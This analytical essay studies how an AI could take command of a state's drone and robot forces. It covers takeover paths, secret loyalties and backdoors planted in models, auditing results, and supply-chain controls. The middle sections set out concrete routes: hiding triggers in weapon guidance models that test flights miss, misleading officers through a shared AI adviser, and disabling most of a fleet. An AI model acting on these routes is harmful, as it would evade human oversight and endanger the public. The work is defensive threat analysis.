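Factories have many more robots than armies do, though most are bolted to the floor. The world had about 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a September 2026 press release from the International Federation of Robotics. Companies installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 354,000 of them in China. At 9% a year, the stock takes about eight years to double, far longer than the one to three years that an AI-directed buildup might need for its first doubling. The federation expects installations to rise to 806,000 in 2029, so it doesn't foresee an industrial explosion this decade.

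China had about 2 million industrial robots, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). The country's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 puts robotics at the center of industrial policy.

Humanoids are still rare, and estimates of their number differ. For the first half of 2026, Smart Analytics Global, a California research firm, counted about 19,100 shipped worldwide, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*. The research firm IDC credited China with more than 19,000, or 77.9% of the total, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), which implies about 24,000 worldwide.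 ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares the lower counts with a claim of over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone, made by a Chinese industry alliance that has an interest in a high number.

The jobs humanoids do matter more for a takeover than their number. Counterpoint found that over 60% went to entertainment, education, research and data collection, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, according to UDN's *全球機器人上半年出貨飆增三倍 陸企包辦五強*. The last two categories, which cover the work an automated factory would need, received about 4,000 robots in half a year. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, but "commercial" may include the shows and shop guides that Counterpoint lists separately. Carmakers that test humanoids usually use fewer than ten, according to Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики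 по целия свят*.

Forecasts for all of 2026 range from about 50,000 humanoids to Bank of America's 90,000. *AI 2027* imagines factories making a million robots a month at the end of 2028, a rate at which 90,000 would take less than three days.

### How much a drone decides for itself

The simplest attack drones send video by radio to a pilot, who steers until the drone hits something. The American company Neros, which won the close-quarters part of the second Gauntlet, makes an FPV drone of this type, the Archer. A jammer or a hill can break the connection, and the pilot can usually fly only one drone at a time. But an AI with access to the control stations could read the video and steer in the pilot's place, so a lack of onboard autonomy gives little protection against capture.

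Other drones unwind a thin optical fiber behind them as they fly. The fiber carries the video and the commands, so a jammer can't break the link and the drone gives off no control signal for a defender to detect. Russia fielded one, the Prince Vandal of Novgorod, in 2024. The length of fiber on the spool limits how far these drones can fly, and somebody has to set up the other end of the fiber.

Some drones can guide themselves over the last stretch of flight. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the drone's software tracks that shape and steers toward it. If the link fails, the drone keeps going and nobody can call it back. Auterion, which entered both Gauntlets, announced in July 2025 that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits of this kind.

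A weapon chooses its own targets when its software matches sensor data to a stored description and attacks without human approval. Navies have long accepted this as a defense against missiles. Once the crew of an American warship puts its Phalanx gun in automatic mode, the gun can by itself search for, track and fire at incoming missiles. Evidence of drones attacking people this way is thin. In 2021 United Nations investigators wrote that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya could attack without a data link to an operator, but they did not establish that one had chosen a human target. Rules about human judgment in the use of force mainly concern weapons of this kind.

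Long-range drones such as the Shahed don't fit neatly into this order. They fly for hours with no pilot and very little human attention, but they don't choose what to hit, because people enter the target coordinates before launch.

The Pentagon describes the drones it wants from the Drone Dominance Program as "lethal, AI-enabled". That could mean anything from steadier flight to choosing targets without a person, so it's unclear from the label how much a person decides. The $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy, meaning drones that coordinate with one another, is so far only a request.

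### Eight facts about a fleet

Someone who has to judge a safeguard needs to know eight things about the fleet it is supposed to stop. The first three are the number of drones, the monthly output and the losses. Together they show how the fleet changes from month to month:

next month's fleet = this month's fleet × (1 − loss rate) + monthly output

The fourth fact is how many parts the factory has in stock, which shows how long it can keep working after its suppliers stop delivering. A large stock can make a trade restriction useless for months.

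The next three concern control. The first is the command link, the path by which orders reach the drone, which can be radio, fiber, satellite, a mobile phone network or none at all. The second is what the drone does if it loses that link. Depending on its software, it might land, fly home, circle until its battery runs out or carry on with its attack, which is the hardest response for humans to stop. The third is who can change the software, because that person or company can change how the drone responds to a lost link and everything else it does. It may be the manufacturer, a military office or a commander in the field.

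The last fact is what the fleet still needs from human hands, such as charging or fueling, attaching warheads, loading launchers and making repairs.

The table applies the list to the Drone Dominance Program as of September 2026 and to the hypothetical state's 100,000 drones, from here on called the example fleet. Using the same fleet throughout makes the safeguards easier to compare.

| Fact | Drone Dominance Program | Example fleet |
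|---|---|---|
| Number | About 30,000 ordered and 60,000 more planned; the first few thousand delivered or nearly ready in June | 100,000 |
| Monthly output | About 6,000, if suppliers kept to the first schedule | 5,000 |
| Losses | Each attack uses up a drone; no announced rate for training and accidents | 2% a month |
| Stored parts | Not announced | Enough for six months |
| Command link | Not announced; the long-range models flew 15 km in tests | Varies with the safeguard under test |
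| Behavior when the link is lost | Not announced | Varies with the safeguard under test |
| Who can change the software | Nine companies on the winners' lists; rules for updates not announced | One software supplier |
| Human hands | Soldiers probably carry and launch the drones; warheads come from separate makers | Varies with the safeguard under test |

The output figure for the American program is my inference. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Picks 25 Vendors for Drone Dominance Phase I* describes a five-month delivery period for the first orders, and 30,000 drones over five months comes to 6,000 a month. The June deliveries suggest that suppliers started well below that pace. If the program bought 150,000 drones in a six-month phase, suppliers would have to make 25,000 a month.

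Two sources support the entry on human hands. Airforce Technology's *Pentagon must consider force structure in mass drone rollout* quotes Fox Walker, an analyst at the research firm GlobalData, who suspects that most of these drones will each be carried and launched by one soldier. *Pentagon reveals preferred munitions for one-way attack drones* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Northrop Grumman and several startups are competing to supply warheads that fit any drone design. Someone therefore has to bring the drone and its warhead together. A government could keep a simple check on the fleet by storing the two separately under different officers, though this would slow its use.

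Public information about the American program covers how many drones the Pentagon buys and what they cost, but omits most of what a planner would need to know about how they are controlled. Some of that secrecy is reasonable, since knowing what a drone does when it loses its link would help an enemy. But legislators and inspectors with security clearances could ask for those facts before approving the next order, and outsiders could ask whether anyone had requested them.

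The example fleet is close in size to the roughly 90,000 drones that the Pentagon had ordered or planned to order by September. Its factory makes 60,000 drones a year, about 1% of what analysts expect Ukraine to make, and its stored parts are enough for another 30,000. The loss rate of 2% a month assumes peacetime training, accidents and wear. If the state used drones as fast as Ukraine probably makes them, it would use up all 100,000 in about a week. An AI that captured a fleet of one-way drones would have many weapons but could use each only once, so it would need the factories, or a quick victory, to hold on to power.

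The example fleet has a single software supplier, which makes it easier to capture than the American program appears to be. But the nine American winners may share components or software, so the number of companies may overstate their independence.

### What the fleets could do without people

Without human support, today's armed fleets could probably keep fighting for hours or days, not months. Small attack drones fly for minutes, and none can fetch a new battery or attach its own warhead. An AI in command of the example fleet could launch only the drones that people had already prepared, which would be 2,000 out of 100,000 if 2% were loaded and ready. Long-range drones can do more damage per launch, but crews still have to fuel them and put them on launchers. A ship's Phalanx gun can fire without a person approving each shot, but sailors have to reload it once its magazine is empty.

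These limits protect the public only if the people involved refuse to help, and in a captured system they may see no reason to. A soldier who loads a launcher sees an ordinary order from headquarters, much as the armed forces do in *AI 2027*. A fleet that needs human crews gives them a chance to stop it, but somebody has to warn them in time through a channel the AI does not control.

People can also do the physical work long before the attack. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked parked bombers deep inside Russia with drones it had smuggled in by truck. The truck roofs opened by remote control, and pilots far away flew the drones. Because the drones were already loaded, no loader at the site could have stopped the attack by walking away. Unarmed camera drones need even less human labor. Companies already sell docking stations where the drones can take off, land and recharge with nobody nearby,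 although a person still has to repair them.

The need for pilots is shrinking faster than any other dependence on people. Once software can steer a drone through its last few hundred meters, a supplier can copy it onto every compatible drone for almost nothing. The 33,000 kits that Auterion promised would equip a third of the example fleet. Crews can also stay further from their targets. In the first Gauntlet, only 24% of the drones reached 10 kilometers, while in the second, all 11 models that flew the long-distance test reached 15. This comparison somewhat overstates the progress, because the second figure covers only models entered for long distance.

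Physical work is changing more slowly. Companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics, according to IFR (2026). Many of these move goods across the flat floors of warehouses and hospitals, which is easier than rearming a drone in a muddy field. Repair will probably need people longest, because faults vary and a mechanic has to find each one before fixing it. The Pentagon has asked for three times as much money for supply under attack as for collaborative autonomy, so the gap could narrow. Spending on launchers that keep armed drones ready for months would be a clearer warning than more humanoids, because these launchers need no loading crew in the last hours before an attack and no advance in robotics.

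## Tracing how an AI could come to command a state's forces

Even armed drones on ready launchers need an order to launch. An AI could gain control of that order in four ways. Officials could hand it authority because it performs well. It could design or train the models inside the weapons and give those models its own aims. It could break into systems it did not build. Or it could leave humans in command and steer them through the information and advice it gives them.

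The fullest study of the subject, *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), is about human plotters. It describes how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a state, even an established democracy. It assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at hacking, weapons design and strategy, and makes no claim about how many people would want to try.

### The AI-enabled coups report

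The report names three conditions that would make such a coup more likely. One is an AI workforce with a singular loyalty, which openly obeys one leader. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can stall when given orders they dislike. A head of state who replaced them with obedient machines would remove that constraint, and might be able to do so legally. In a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says he thinks the spirit of the US Constitution forbids a robot army that simply obeys the president, but he is not confident that the text does.

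Like a spy, an AI with a secret loyalty appears to serve the institution that uses it while advancing someone else's interests. Davidson and colleagues consider the head of a leading AI company the most likely beneficiary. In their account, the executive first replaces staff with openly obedient AI, then orders it to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation passes the loyalty to the next, until one of them controls military equipment. In April 2025, they thought it would be very hard to do this to a prominent model unnoticed, because it would take so much technical work. That protection would weaken once AI did the research with few people watching.

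Exclusive access means a few people can use far stronger AI than everyone else. They could use it to plan a coup, hack their opponents or install the two kinds of loyalty. A short lead might be enough. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will bring as much AI progress as three years at the recent pace.

### Why coups have needed soldiers

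Davidson's account of ordinary coups follows *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers rarely want to fight their own army, so most try to end up on the winning side. A plotter has to convince them that everyone else has already accepted the coup. Plotters seize radio stations and announce a victory that sounds believable. Some call the top generals together, declare that everyone present supports the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. If nobody does, the generals start to support the coup because each believes the others do.

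The same logic can defeat a coup. In April 1961 retired French generals used paratroopers to seize Algiers overnight, aiming to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. On April 23 de Gaulle went on television and radio and forbade every soldier to carry out the generals' orders. Conscripts across Algeria heard him on transistor radios, and many stopped obeying officers who had joined the revolt, which collapsed within days. The broadcast worked partly because each conscript knew that the others had heard it too.

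A machine that follows whoever holds the command codes would have kept guarding the generals' buildings. An army of such machines would also remove the warning that comes from recruiting people, some of whom talk, and weaken a check that operates after a coup. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society, including soldiers, was unhappy with its rule. With enough AI workers, a new ruler could also ignore strikes.

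Human soldiers can refuse to take part in a coup, but this safeguard works better in some countries than in others. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, few of them in mature democracies, where soldiers expect one another to obey the law. Those democracies would therefore lose the most protection by automating their forces.

Designers could try to build machines that can refuse orders. Davidson and colleagues want military AI that sometimes refuses an order even when a commander insists that it is legal. They note that people may not trust a machine to make that judgment in a constitutional crisis, and that a plotter with a strong AI adviser could search for a legal argument that persuades the military AI. A misaligned AI could also use its permission to overrule commanders as an excuse to ignore an order to shut down. A sensible rule would let the AI refuse to use force but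 require it to obey any order to stop.

### What a human coup and an AI takeover have in common

Davidson and his co-authors' argument implies that a human-led coup and an AI takeover would share most of their steps. In both, machines replace people in the armed forces, control of the machines becomes concentrated, and the remaining humans lose the means to object. They warn that a coup carried out with a deceptively misaligned AI might succeed only until the AI seized power for itself. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that a president who wrongly believed his robot army was loyal would be laying the groundwork for an AI takeover. Until the AI stopped obeying, an observer would see the same events either way. A limit on how much force one person can direct would therefore obstruct both.

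The main difference is that fear of misalignment could deter a human plotter but not a misaligned AI. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, argued that an executive who manages to train an AI to hide its loyalty should worry that it is also hiding aims of its own. Even a 5% chance of that might deter an executive who is already comfortable. Davidson was not convinced, because the company might have private tests that the AI has never learned to pass, and it might already have decided that the model was safe enough to sell. He did concede that a plotter would want to push the AI into the military faster than competitors would, so a real fear of misalignment would hold some people back.

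Davidson also expects secret loyalties to become possible before an AI can scheme successfully on its own. A company could assign a million AI researchers to teach a model to pass every test, while a scheming model would have to work out for itself what the tests were and when to act. If he is right, a state might first face AI that is secretly loyal to people, and the safeguards adopted against it would already be in place when AI could scheme on its own.

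Better alignment, meaning success in making an AI do what its developers want, lowers the risk that an AI takes over. But a leader who knows that the machines will reliably obey has less reason to hesitate before using them.

### How each path would work

An AI could gain authority over a state's forces without deceiving anyone at the start. A system that spots incoming drones sooner than officers do might first recommend targets, then act when nobody answers in time, and later act first and report afterward. Each step looks reasonable because a force that requires human approval for every shot may lose to one that doesn't. Davidson and colleagues expect military competition to drive this process and crises to speed it up, since using a poorly vetted system can seem like the lesser evil in a war. The armed forces in *AI 2027* give in to such pressure. The handover would leave a record in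 orders, budgets and rule changes, so legislators could interrupt it early. Reversing it would be harder once the officers who used to do the work had left.

The path through design could start with ordinary contractors using the leading AI to write weapons software because their competitors do. An AI with its own aims could train the resulting models to serve it, or leave small flaws in the software to exploit later. The report suggests that flaws are the more likely method when inspectors examine the weapons more closely than they examine the AI that designed them. An audit at the time of purchase may come too late, because by then AI inside the developer could have put great effort into passing it.

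Davidson is unsure whether this would work across a whole military. He expects hundreds of specialized AI systems to run hundreds of kinds of equipment, with contractors' staff and weaker AIs reviewing the designs. Giving all these systems the same hidden loyalty might be impossible. The example fleet has much less protection of this kind because it has a single software supplier.

An AI that had no part in building the weapons would have to break into them. Davidson and colleagues describe an intruder that disables some systems and seizes others at the same time, which is easier if most share the same flaws. In 2025 they judged that militaries were already vulnerable to cyberattack but did not yet have enough autonomous weapons for a hacker to stage a coup. Hacking ability has risen since then, and in 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because it was skilled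 at finding and exploiting software flaws. Commanding a fleet is harder than finding a flaw, because the intruder also has to keep the owners from noticing and taking back control.

An AI could steer commanders without access to the weapons. In one of the report's scenarios, most of a country's officers rely on the same AI adviser because it is the best available. A few plotters hack it so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. By Singh's account, that message could decide the outcome. A misaligned AI that was already the adviser could send the same message without any hacking. Davidson suspects that AI will become good at persuasion before it becomes good at strategy, because its training text contains many conversations that show what persuades people but far fewer clear records of how a plan turned out. If so, an AI could mislead officers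 before it could run a war for them.

### Testing whether auditors can find a hidden loyalty

The design path depends on hidden aims getting past the developer's tests. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when they saw a hidden trigger, and found that the behavior could persist through safety training. Training the models on adversarial examples sometimes taught them to hide it better.

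More recently, in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested whether auditors can find a loyalty planted in a model. They trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to encourage harmful acts when a user already held extreme views and the act would help one particular politician. Otherwise, the models were supposed to behave like normal assistants. In 200 conversations per model that should have triggered the loyalty, it appeared about 70% of the time at every size. It appeared by mistake in at most about 1 in 40 conversations without the trigger and 1 in 100 that involved a different politician.

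Auditors who could see only the models' answers then tried five techniques, such as asking directly or writing the beginning of the model's reply, with 30 attempts per technique on each model. They detected nothing when they knew only that a secret loyalty might exist, or when they also knew what kind of conversation triggered it. Once they knew the politician's name, the detection rate ranged from 0 to 17%, depending on the technique and the model. An automated auditing agent did no better until it knew both the name and the trigger. Even then its results were hard to interpret, because 40 to 50% of its conversations with the three loyal models showed the behavior, but so did 70% of those with the smallest model before it was trained to be loyal.

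Misaligned AI is harder to audit for because an AI with aims of its own gives auditors no name to test. When they suspect a human plot, they can list the few people who would benefit, such as a president or a chief executive, and test the AI for loyalty to each one.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger asked another AI to rate 100 conversations sampled from each model's training data. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest concern rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three was. At the higher rate, the sample would contain about 12 poisoned conversations, so the monitor gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. Finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation, but only if the auditor can see the data. Other research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that an attacker could write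 training data that looks innocent to such a monitor.

The results justify distrust of audits that rely on conversation alone. They are weaker evidence on whether a loyalty would last, because Lamerton and Roger did not try to remove the loyalty they studied with further safety training. Access to a model's internal workings might also help auditors a great deal. In a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found an aim the organizers had planted in a model. The team that failed had access to neither the model's internal workings nor its training data.

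A drone's guidance model is a different kind of target because it can't answer an auditor's questions. An attacker also wouldn't need to give it anything as flexible as loyalty to a politician. Lamerton and Roger trained a model to give one fixed response to one fixed phrase, and it did so every time after fewer than 1,000 examples. Training in loyalty to a politician took about 60,000 examples and was still less reliable. If weapons models behave similarly, a simple trigger would be much easier to hide in them than a loyalty. Test flights would be unlikely to reveal the trigger, because they would have to include it by chance.

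### How much of a force an AI would need

Coups have succeeded with tiny forces. Davidson and colleagues cite the 60 soldiers who deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967 and the ten who carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. They also cite Gabon, where about 150 soldiers removed President Léon M'Ba in 1964 (the report misdates the coup to 1963). That example is weaker because French troops restored M'Ba within two days.

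Davidson told AXRP that a plotter might need only 10% of the machines, provided the other 90% did nothing in the confusion. In the example fleet of 100,000 drones, with 2% loaded and ready, an AI that captured 10% could launch 200 drones against the human commanders' 1,800. Capturing 20% would still leave it heavily outnumbered, with 400 against 1,600. If it kept its 10% and disabled the rest, its 200 would face no drones. Disabling the rest would therefore help the AI more than capturing a somewhat larger share.

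That is still not enough to rule a country. The 60 soldiers in Dahomey did not defeat the army, whose other units let the coup stand. Soldiers may accept a fellow officer as the likely winner, but few would accept an AI that way. The AI would need a human to act as its front, or orders that seemed to come from the real chain of command. Otherwise it would have to win a war against troops, police and air defenses with single-use drones.

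A safety rule that makes machines stand down whenever the legal position is unclear would prevent them from attacking citizens, but also from stopping the captured 10%. A state that adopts the rule needs another force, under human command, that can still act.

The table gives my judgment of how well three existing barriers would work on each path.

| Path | Divided command | Separate networks | Human crews |
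|---|---|---|---|
| Officials hand over authority | Strong, if the limits come first | Weak | Moderate, while crews still load and launch |
| The AI designs the models | Weak, since the models can ignore orders | Moderate; they block remote signals but not built-in behavior | Strong for drones not yet loaded |
| The AI breaks in | Weak | Strong against remote attack | Strong for drones not yet loaded |
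| The AI steers commanders | Moderate, if officers use different advisers | Weak | Weak, unless crews have other sources of news |

Under divided command, no single person can direct enough machines to stage a coup. The report proposes sending orders through several officials, or requiring several senior officials to approve them, and possibly letting judges veto them. It also recommends that several AI developers supply the military. Requiring several approvals takes time, so commanders will press for exceptions in a crisis. The requirement also fails if every official consults the same AI before signing. The planned US Autonomous Warfare Command would instead centralize command.

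Separate networks make it harder for an intruder to seize or disable everything at once, because breaking into one unit's systems doesn't give access to the others. But the separation can be breached. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium plant that was not connected to the internet, probably after someone carried it in on a removable drive. Separation protects even less against an AI that trained the models before they were installed.

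Human crews are the strongest of the three barriers for the example fleet as it stands, because people still have to prepare all but 2,000 of its drones. The crews could refuse, as the conscripts did in Algeria, if they learned in time that their orders were false. The conscripts had radios that the generals did not control. A launch crew today would need an equally independent channel and a way to check who is speaking on it, such as code words on paper, because an AI could imitate a president's voice.

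## Restricting parts and machines before a fleet is built

Launch crews can stop only drones that a factory has already delivered. Cutting off the factory's parts would take effect earlier, and it would work even if nobody in the armed forces recognized a false order. The obvious target is a chokepoint, a part or machine that comes from so few suppliers that withholding it slows production. China and the United States already restrict trade in drone and robot parts because of their rivalry, so there is some evidence, mostly from Ukraine, of what happens when supplies tighten.

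### What drones and humanoid robots consist of

A small attack drone has a frame, four or more electric motors, a battery, a radio, a camera and a flight controller (the circuit board that keeps it stable). A humanoid robot also has motors and batteries, plus dozens of joints. Many of these joints need gears or screws to turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement, and sensors to track position and force. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* estimates that the parts for one humanoid cost $30,000 to $150,000, with the motorized joints making up 40 to 60% of that.

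The market shares in the table come from that article, its companion chart in McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge*, and a trade report by Humanoid.guide (2026). Drone figures come from CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War*, the British defense think tank RUSI (2025), and AP's *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?*. The last column is an inference from the number of makers and how hard they are to replace.

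| Part | Main makers | Source | Chokepoint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor magnets (both) | China 90%; Japan and the US 3% each | McKinsey | Yes |
| Battery materials (both) | China processes about two-thirds of the world's lithium and over 70% of its graphite for batteries | CSIS | Yes, although several countries make finished cells |
| Thermal cameras (drones) | Europe makes about 600,000 sensors a year; Ukraine alone needs 4 million | AP | For very large fleets |
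| Simple chips (drones) | China is the dominant maker | RUSI | Partly |
| Gear reducers (humanoids) | Harmonic drives: Harmonic Drive Systems of Japan 50%, Chinese firms 42%. RV reducers, for heavier joints: Nabtesco of Japan 65% | Humanoid.guide | For buyers outside China |
| Planetary roller screws (humanoids) | SKF of Sweden and a few Asian firms | McKinsey | Yes |
| Precision bearings (humanoids) | China 40%, Japan 25%, Germany 20% | McKinsey | No |
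| Position sensors (humanoids) | China 40%, Japan 30%, Germany 15% | McKinsey | No |
| Six-axis force sensors (humanoids) | ATI, OnRobot and a few others | McKinsey | Yes, for delicate work |
| Onboard computers (humanoids) | Most robot makers buy ready-made modules, chiefly Nvidia's Jetson | McKinsey | Partly |

An embargo on magnets would have to stop very small shipments, or start before the state began stockpiling. Magnets look like the best target because drones and humanoids both need them and one country makes nine-tenths of them, but a drone fleet uses very little. Each small drone motor contains 5 to 15 grams of magnet, according to CSIS, so a four-motor drone needs 20 to 60 grams. The example fleet's factory makes 60,000 drones a year and would use between 1.2 and 3.6 tonnes, so a truck could carry a six-month reserve.

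Humanoids need heavier motors, and Elon Musk has said that a shortage of magnets affected production of Tesla's Optimus robot.

Thermal cameras are a chokepoint only for drone fleets on the scale of Ukraine's. Chinese lenses are cheap because China has plenty of germanium, the raw material, and a Ukrainian camera maker told AP that without Chinese supplies "we are blinded." The example fleet would need at most a tenth of Europe's yearly sensor output, so its government could probably do without China. Larger military drones depend on the West instead, because only a handful of Western plants make the more sensitive infrared detectors they use.

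Roller screws and compact gearboxes are the hardest humanoid parts to get, because makers need special tooling and long testing before they can add capacity. A Japanese refusal to sell would hurt China less than any other buyer, since Chinese firms already supply 42% of harmonic drives and charge 30 to 70% less. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* describes Unitree's G1 humanoid as having no American components. Unitree offers the research version with an Nvidia computer, so that description fits the basic model better.

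Withholding these parts would slow the spread of factories without people, but it would have little effect on a drone program, because drones contain none of the difficult joints.

### The controls in force in late 2026

China relies mainly on licensing. Since April 2025 its exporters have needed case-by-case licenses to sell seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength in a hot motor. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that the rule still applies. In October 2025 China listed five more elements and claimed control over foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths, then paused those additions after a summit with the United States. Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports that the pause now lasts until January 10, 2027.

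China has also suspended, until January 27, its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. But in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, notes that exporters still need licenses and that a separate ban on sales to US military users remains in effect.

China first restricted drone exports in 2023 and has tightened the rules several times since, according to Bloomberg's *China hits back at US tech curbs with tighter drone export rules*. On June 22, 2026, it barred Chinese companies from supplying dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American firms in defense, drones, aerospace and rare earths, according to ABC Color's *China endurece los controles a la exportación de drones de doble uso* (2026). Since August 5, officials have reviewed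 every sale of listed drones and key components to the United States case by case and have not offered simplified licenses, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026). A revision that took effect on November 18 covers autopilots, long-endurance drones and certain engines above set thresholds. The revision also eases exports of some products that civilians now use widely, according to Chen's *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (2026).

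The American limits mostly keep foreign machines out. Most electronic devices need approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can sell them in the United States. In December 2025 the FCC stopped approving new foreign-made drones and critical drone parts, including motors, batteries, cameras and flight controllers. On July 28, 2026, it did the same for mobile robots such as humanoids and four-legged machines. Mondaq's *The FCC's Covered List* explains that previously approved models can stay on sale. The rules name no country, but Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that lawyers and companies widely see China as the target.

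Since October 13 the FCC has also refused certain devices that contain chips or modules from companies it lists by name. It is considering a ban on selling foreign "military-grade" drones, including models already on sale, according to Holland & Knight's *FCC Moves To Restrict Foreign-Made Drones While Clearing The Airspace*. The Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies in June, according to TrendForce's *Humanoid Robots Part 2* (2026).

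The United States also taxes these imports. Since September 3, drones that weigh more than 25 kilograms or have thermal cameras have faced a 100% tariff, and most smaller ones a 25% tariff, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Imposes Section 232 Tariffs On Drones And Their Parts*. The rate is 10 or 15% for drones from several allies. For robots and industrial machinery, the government has so far only issued an official finding, signed on October 28, that imports threaten national security. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026) describes it as an order to negotiate, with tariffs left for later.

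### Prices, output and substitutes in Ukraine

Ukraine is the best test of a parts squeeze, because it buys from China while fighting a country that China favors. *Building the Arsenal*, which the Snake Island Institute wrote with the Ukrainian arms makers' council, describes prices that tripled overnight and assembly lines that stopped for lack of parts costing pennies. The one price it tracks, for the DJI Mavic 3, a popular Chinese camera drone, rose only 12%, from about $2,600 to $2,900, after DJI suspended sales to both sides in April 2022. The arms makers want allied money for local parts production, so the tripled prices are probably the worst cases.

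Output grew despite the price rises and stoppages. Ukraine made 3,000 to 5,000 drones in 2022 and about 4 million in 2025. Between January and June 2023 it imported drone components worth $3.2 million. Over the next six months, when China's first drone controls took effect, those imports more than quadrupled, to $14.4 million. Higher prices may explain some of that increase, but far from all of it.

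Substitution is harder to measure. In the first half of 2024, nearly 89% of Ukraine's drone-related imports by value came from China, and nearly 97% of producers named it as a primary source, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2025). AP found in customs data that the share of imported parts coming directly from China was down to 28% in the first eight months of 2026. Much of that fall reflects how parts are recorded rather than where they are made. Parts that customs officers record as Polish or Czech very likely came from Chinese factories, and one Ukrainian executive admitted to changing product descriptions on government forms.

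Sellers help hide the trade in drone parts. A Ukrainian company wanted antennas like those it had found on a captured Russian drone. The Chinese supplier had developed the antennas for Russia, so it refused at first, then agreed on condition that the deal stay private.

Ukrainian drone makers have replaced some Chinese parts with local ones. Vyriy, which once bought nearly 90% of its components from China, now gets 70 to 80% of them in Ukraine. Other producers still buy up to 40% of theirs from China, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's arms makers reveal the defense sector's most critical shortage* (2026). Parts made in Ukraine also contain foreign components. The Ukrainian share of flight electronics, motors and thermal cameras is at most 25%, according to the military news site Militarnyi, and Ukraine makes no motor magnets on an industrial scale.

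An executive at TAF Industries, a large Ukrainian manufacturer, told AP that a complete switch to Western parts could raise the price of a drone by as much as 60% and cut production by a similar amount. On a fixed budget, a 60% higher price buys 37.5% fewer drones, so the rest of the fall would have to come from shortages of parts that nobody else can supply in time. The executive has good reason to argue against the switch, so the estimate is more likely too high than too low. Even if it is right, about 40% of production would continue.

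### Whom the controls restrain

China's licenses can keep a rival from building a fleet, and the American rules keep out a rival's parts. Both are aimed at foreigners, and neither gives anyone a way to restrain a government that builds its own fleet and can waive its own rules.

The waivers are already routine. The Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security can exempt a foreign drone from the FCC's ban, and the Pentagon can do the same for robots. ExecutiveGov's *FCC Removes 4 Drones From Covered List After DOW Approval* describes one batch of exemptions, which included a Dronus drone and its docking station. The tariffs exempt some heavy-lift parts meant for the Pentagon, and companies on its approved lists got an extra 180 days, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Sets New Drone Section 232 Tariffs*.

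The European Union did something similar with a loan for Ukraine's weapons, which limited parts from outside approved countries to 35% of a drone's value. CNA's *China’s grip on drone components complicates Europe’s defence self-reliance* reports that the European Commission lifted the limit for drones in April 2026 because approved suppliers could not deliver enough in time. Governments in a hurry to arm will usually have a similarly good reason to lift such limits.

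A foreign supplier's refusal to sell, such as China's ban on sales to the US military, is the closest thing to an outside check on a state's own fleet. But planners cannot assume the ban will be in place when needed, because it is part of a trade dispute in which Beijing has been extending its concessions two months at a time. The ban also does not limit a Chinese fleet, since China makes its own magnets, most of its own battery materials and, increasingly, its own robot joints.

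Trade controls work only while a country depends on foreign suppliers, and they also reduce that dependence. American tariff relief and exemptions come with plans to move production to the United States. CSIS recommends reserves of magnets and battery materials, along with more production in allied countries. These measures are sensible protection against a Chinese embargo, but they would also make it harder for anyone to stop a captured American fleet by cutting off its supplies. Another CSIS proposal, however, would make a cutoff easier to plan. The Pentagon can't see who supplies most of its contractors' suppliers, and legislators could use a national database of where each weapon's materials come from to work out how long a factory could run after a cutoff.

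### The example fleet after a cutoff

Suppose every outside supplier stops deliveries to the example fleet's factory on the same day. The factory has parts for six months and keeps building 5,000 drones a month. Losses continue at 2%, so after six months the fleet peaks at

250,000 − 150,000 × 0.98⁶ ≈ 117,000.

Production then stops, and the fleet shrinks by 2% a month. Fourteen months after the cutoff, it is still about as large as it was on the first day. It falls to 50,000 four years after the cutoff, 42 months after production stops.

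The table compares this with four other cases. In the third row, the state can replace 40% of its parts, in line with the TAF estimate, and covers the rest from its stores for ten months. In the last two rows, it makes everything itself.

| Situation | After 6 months | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
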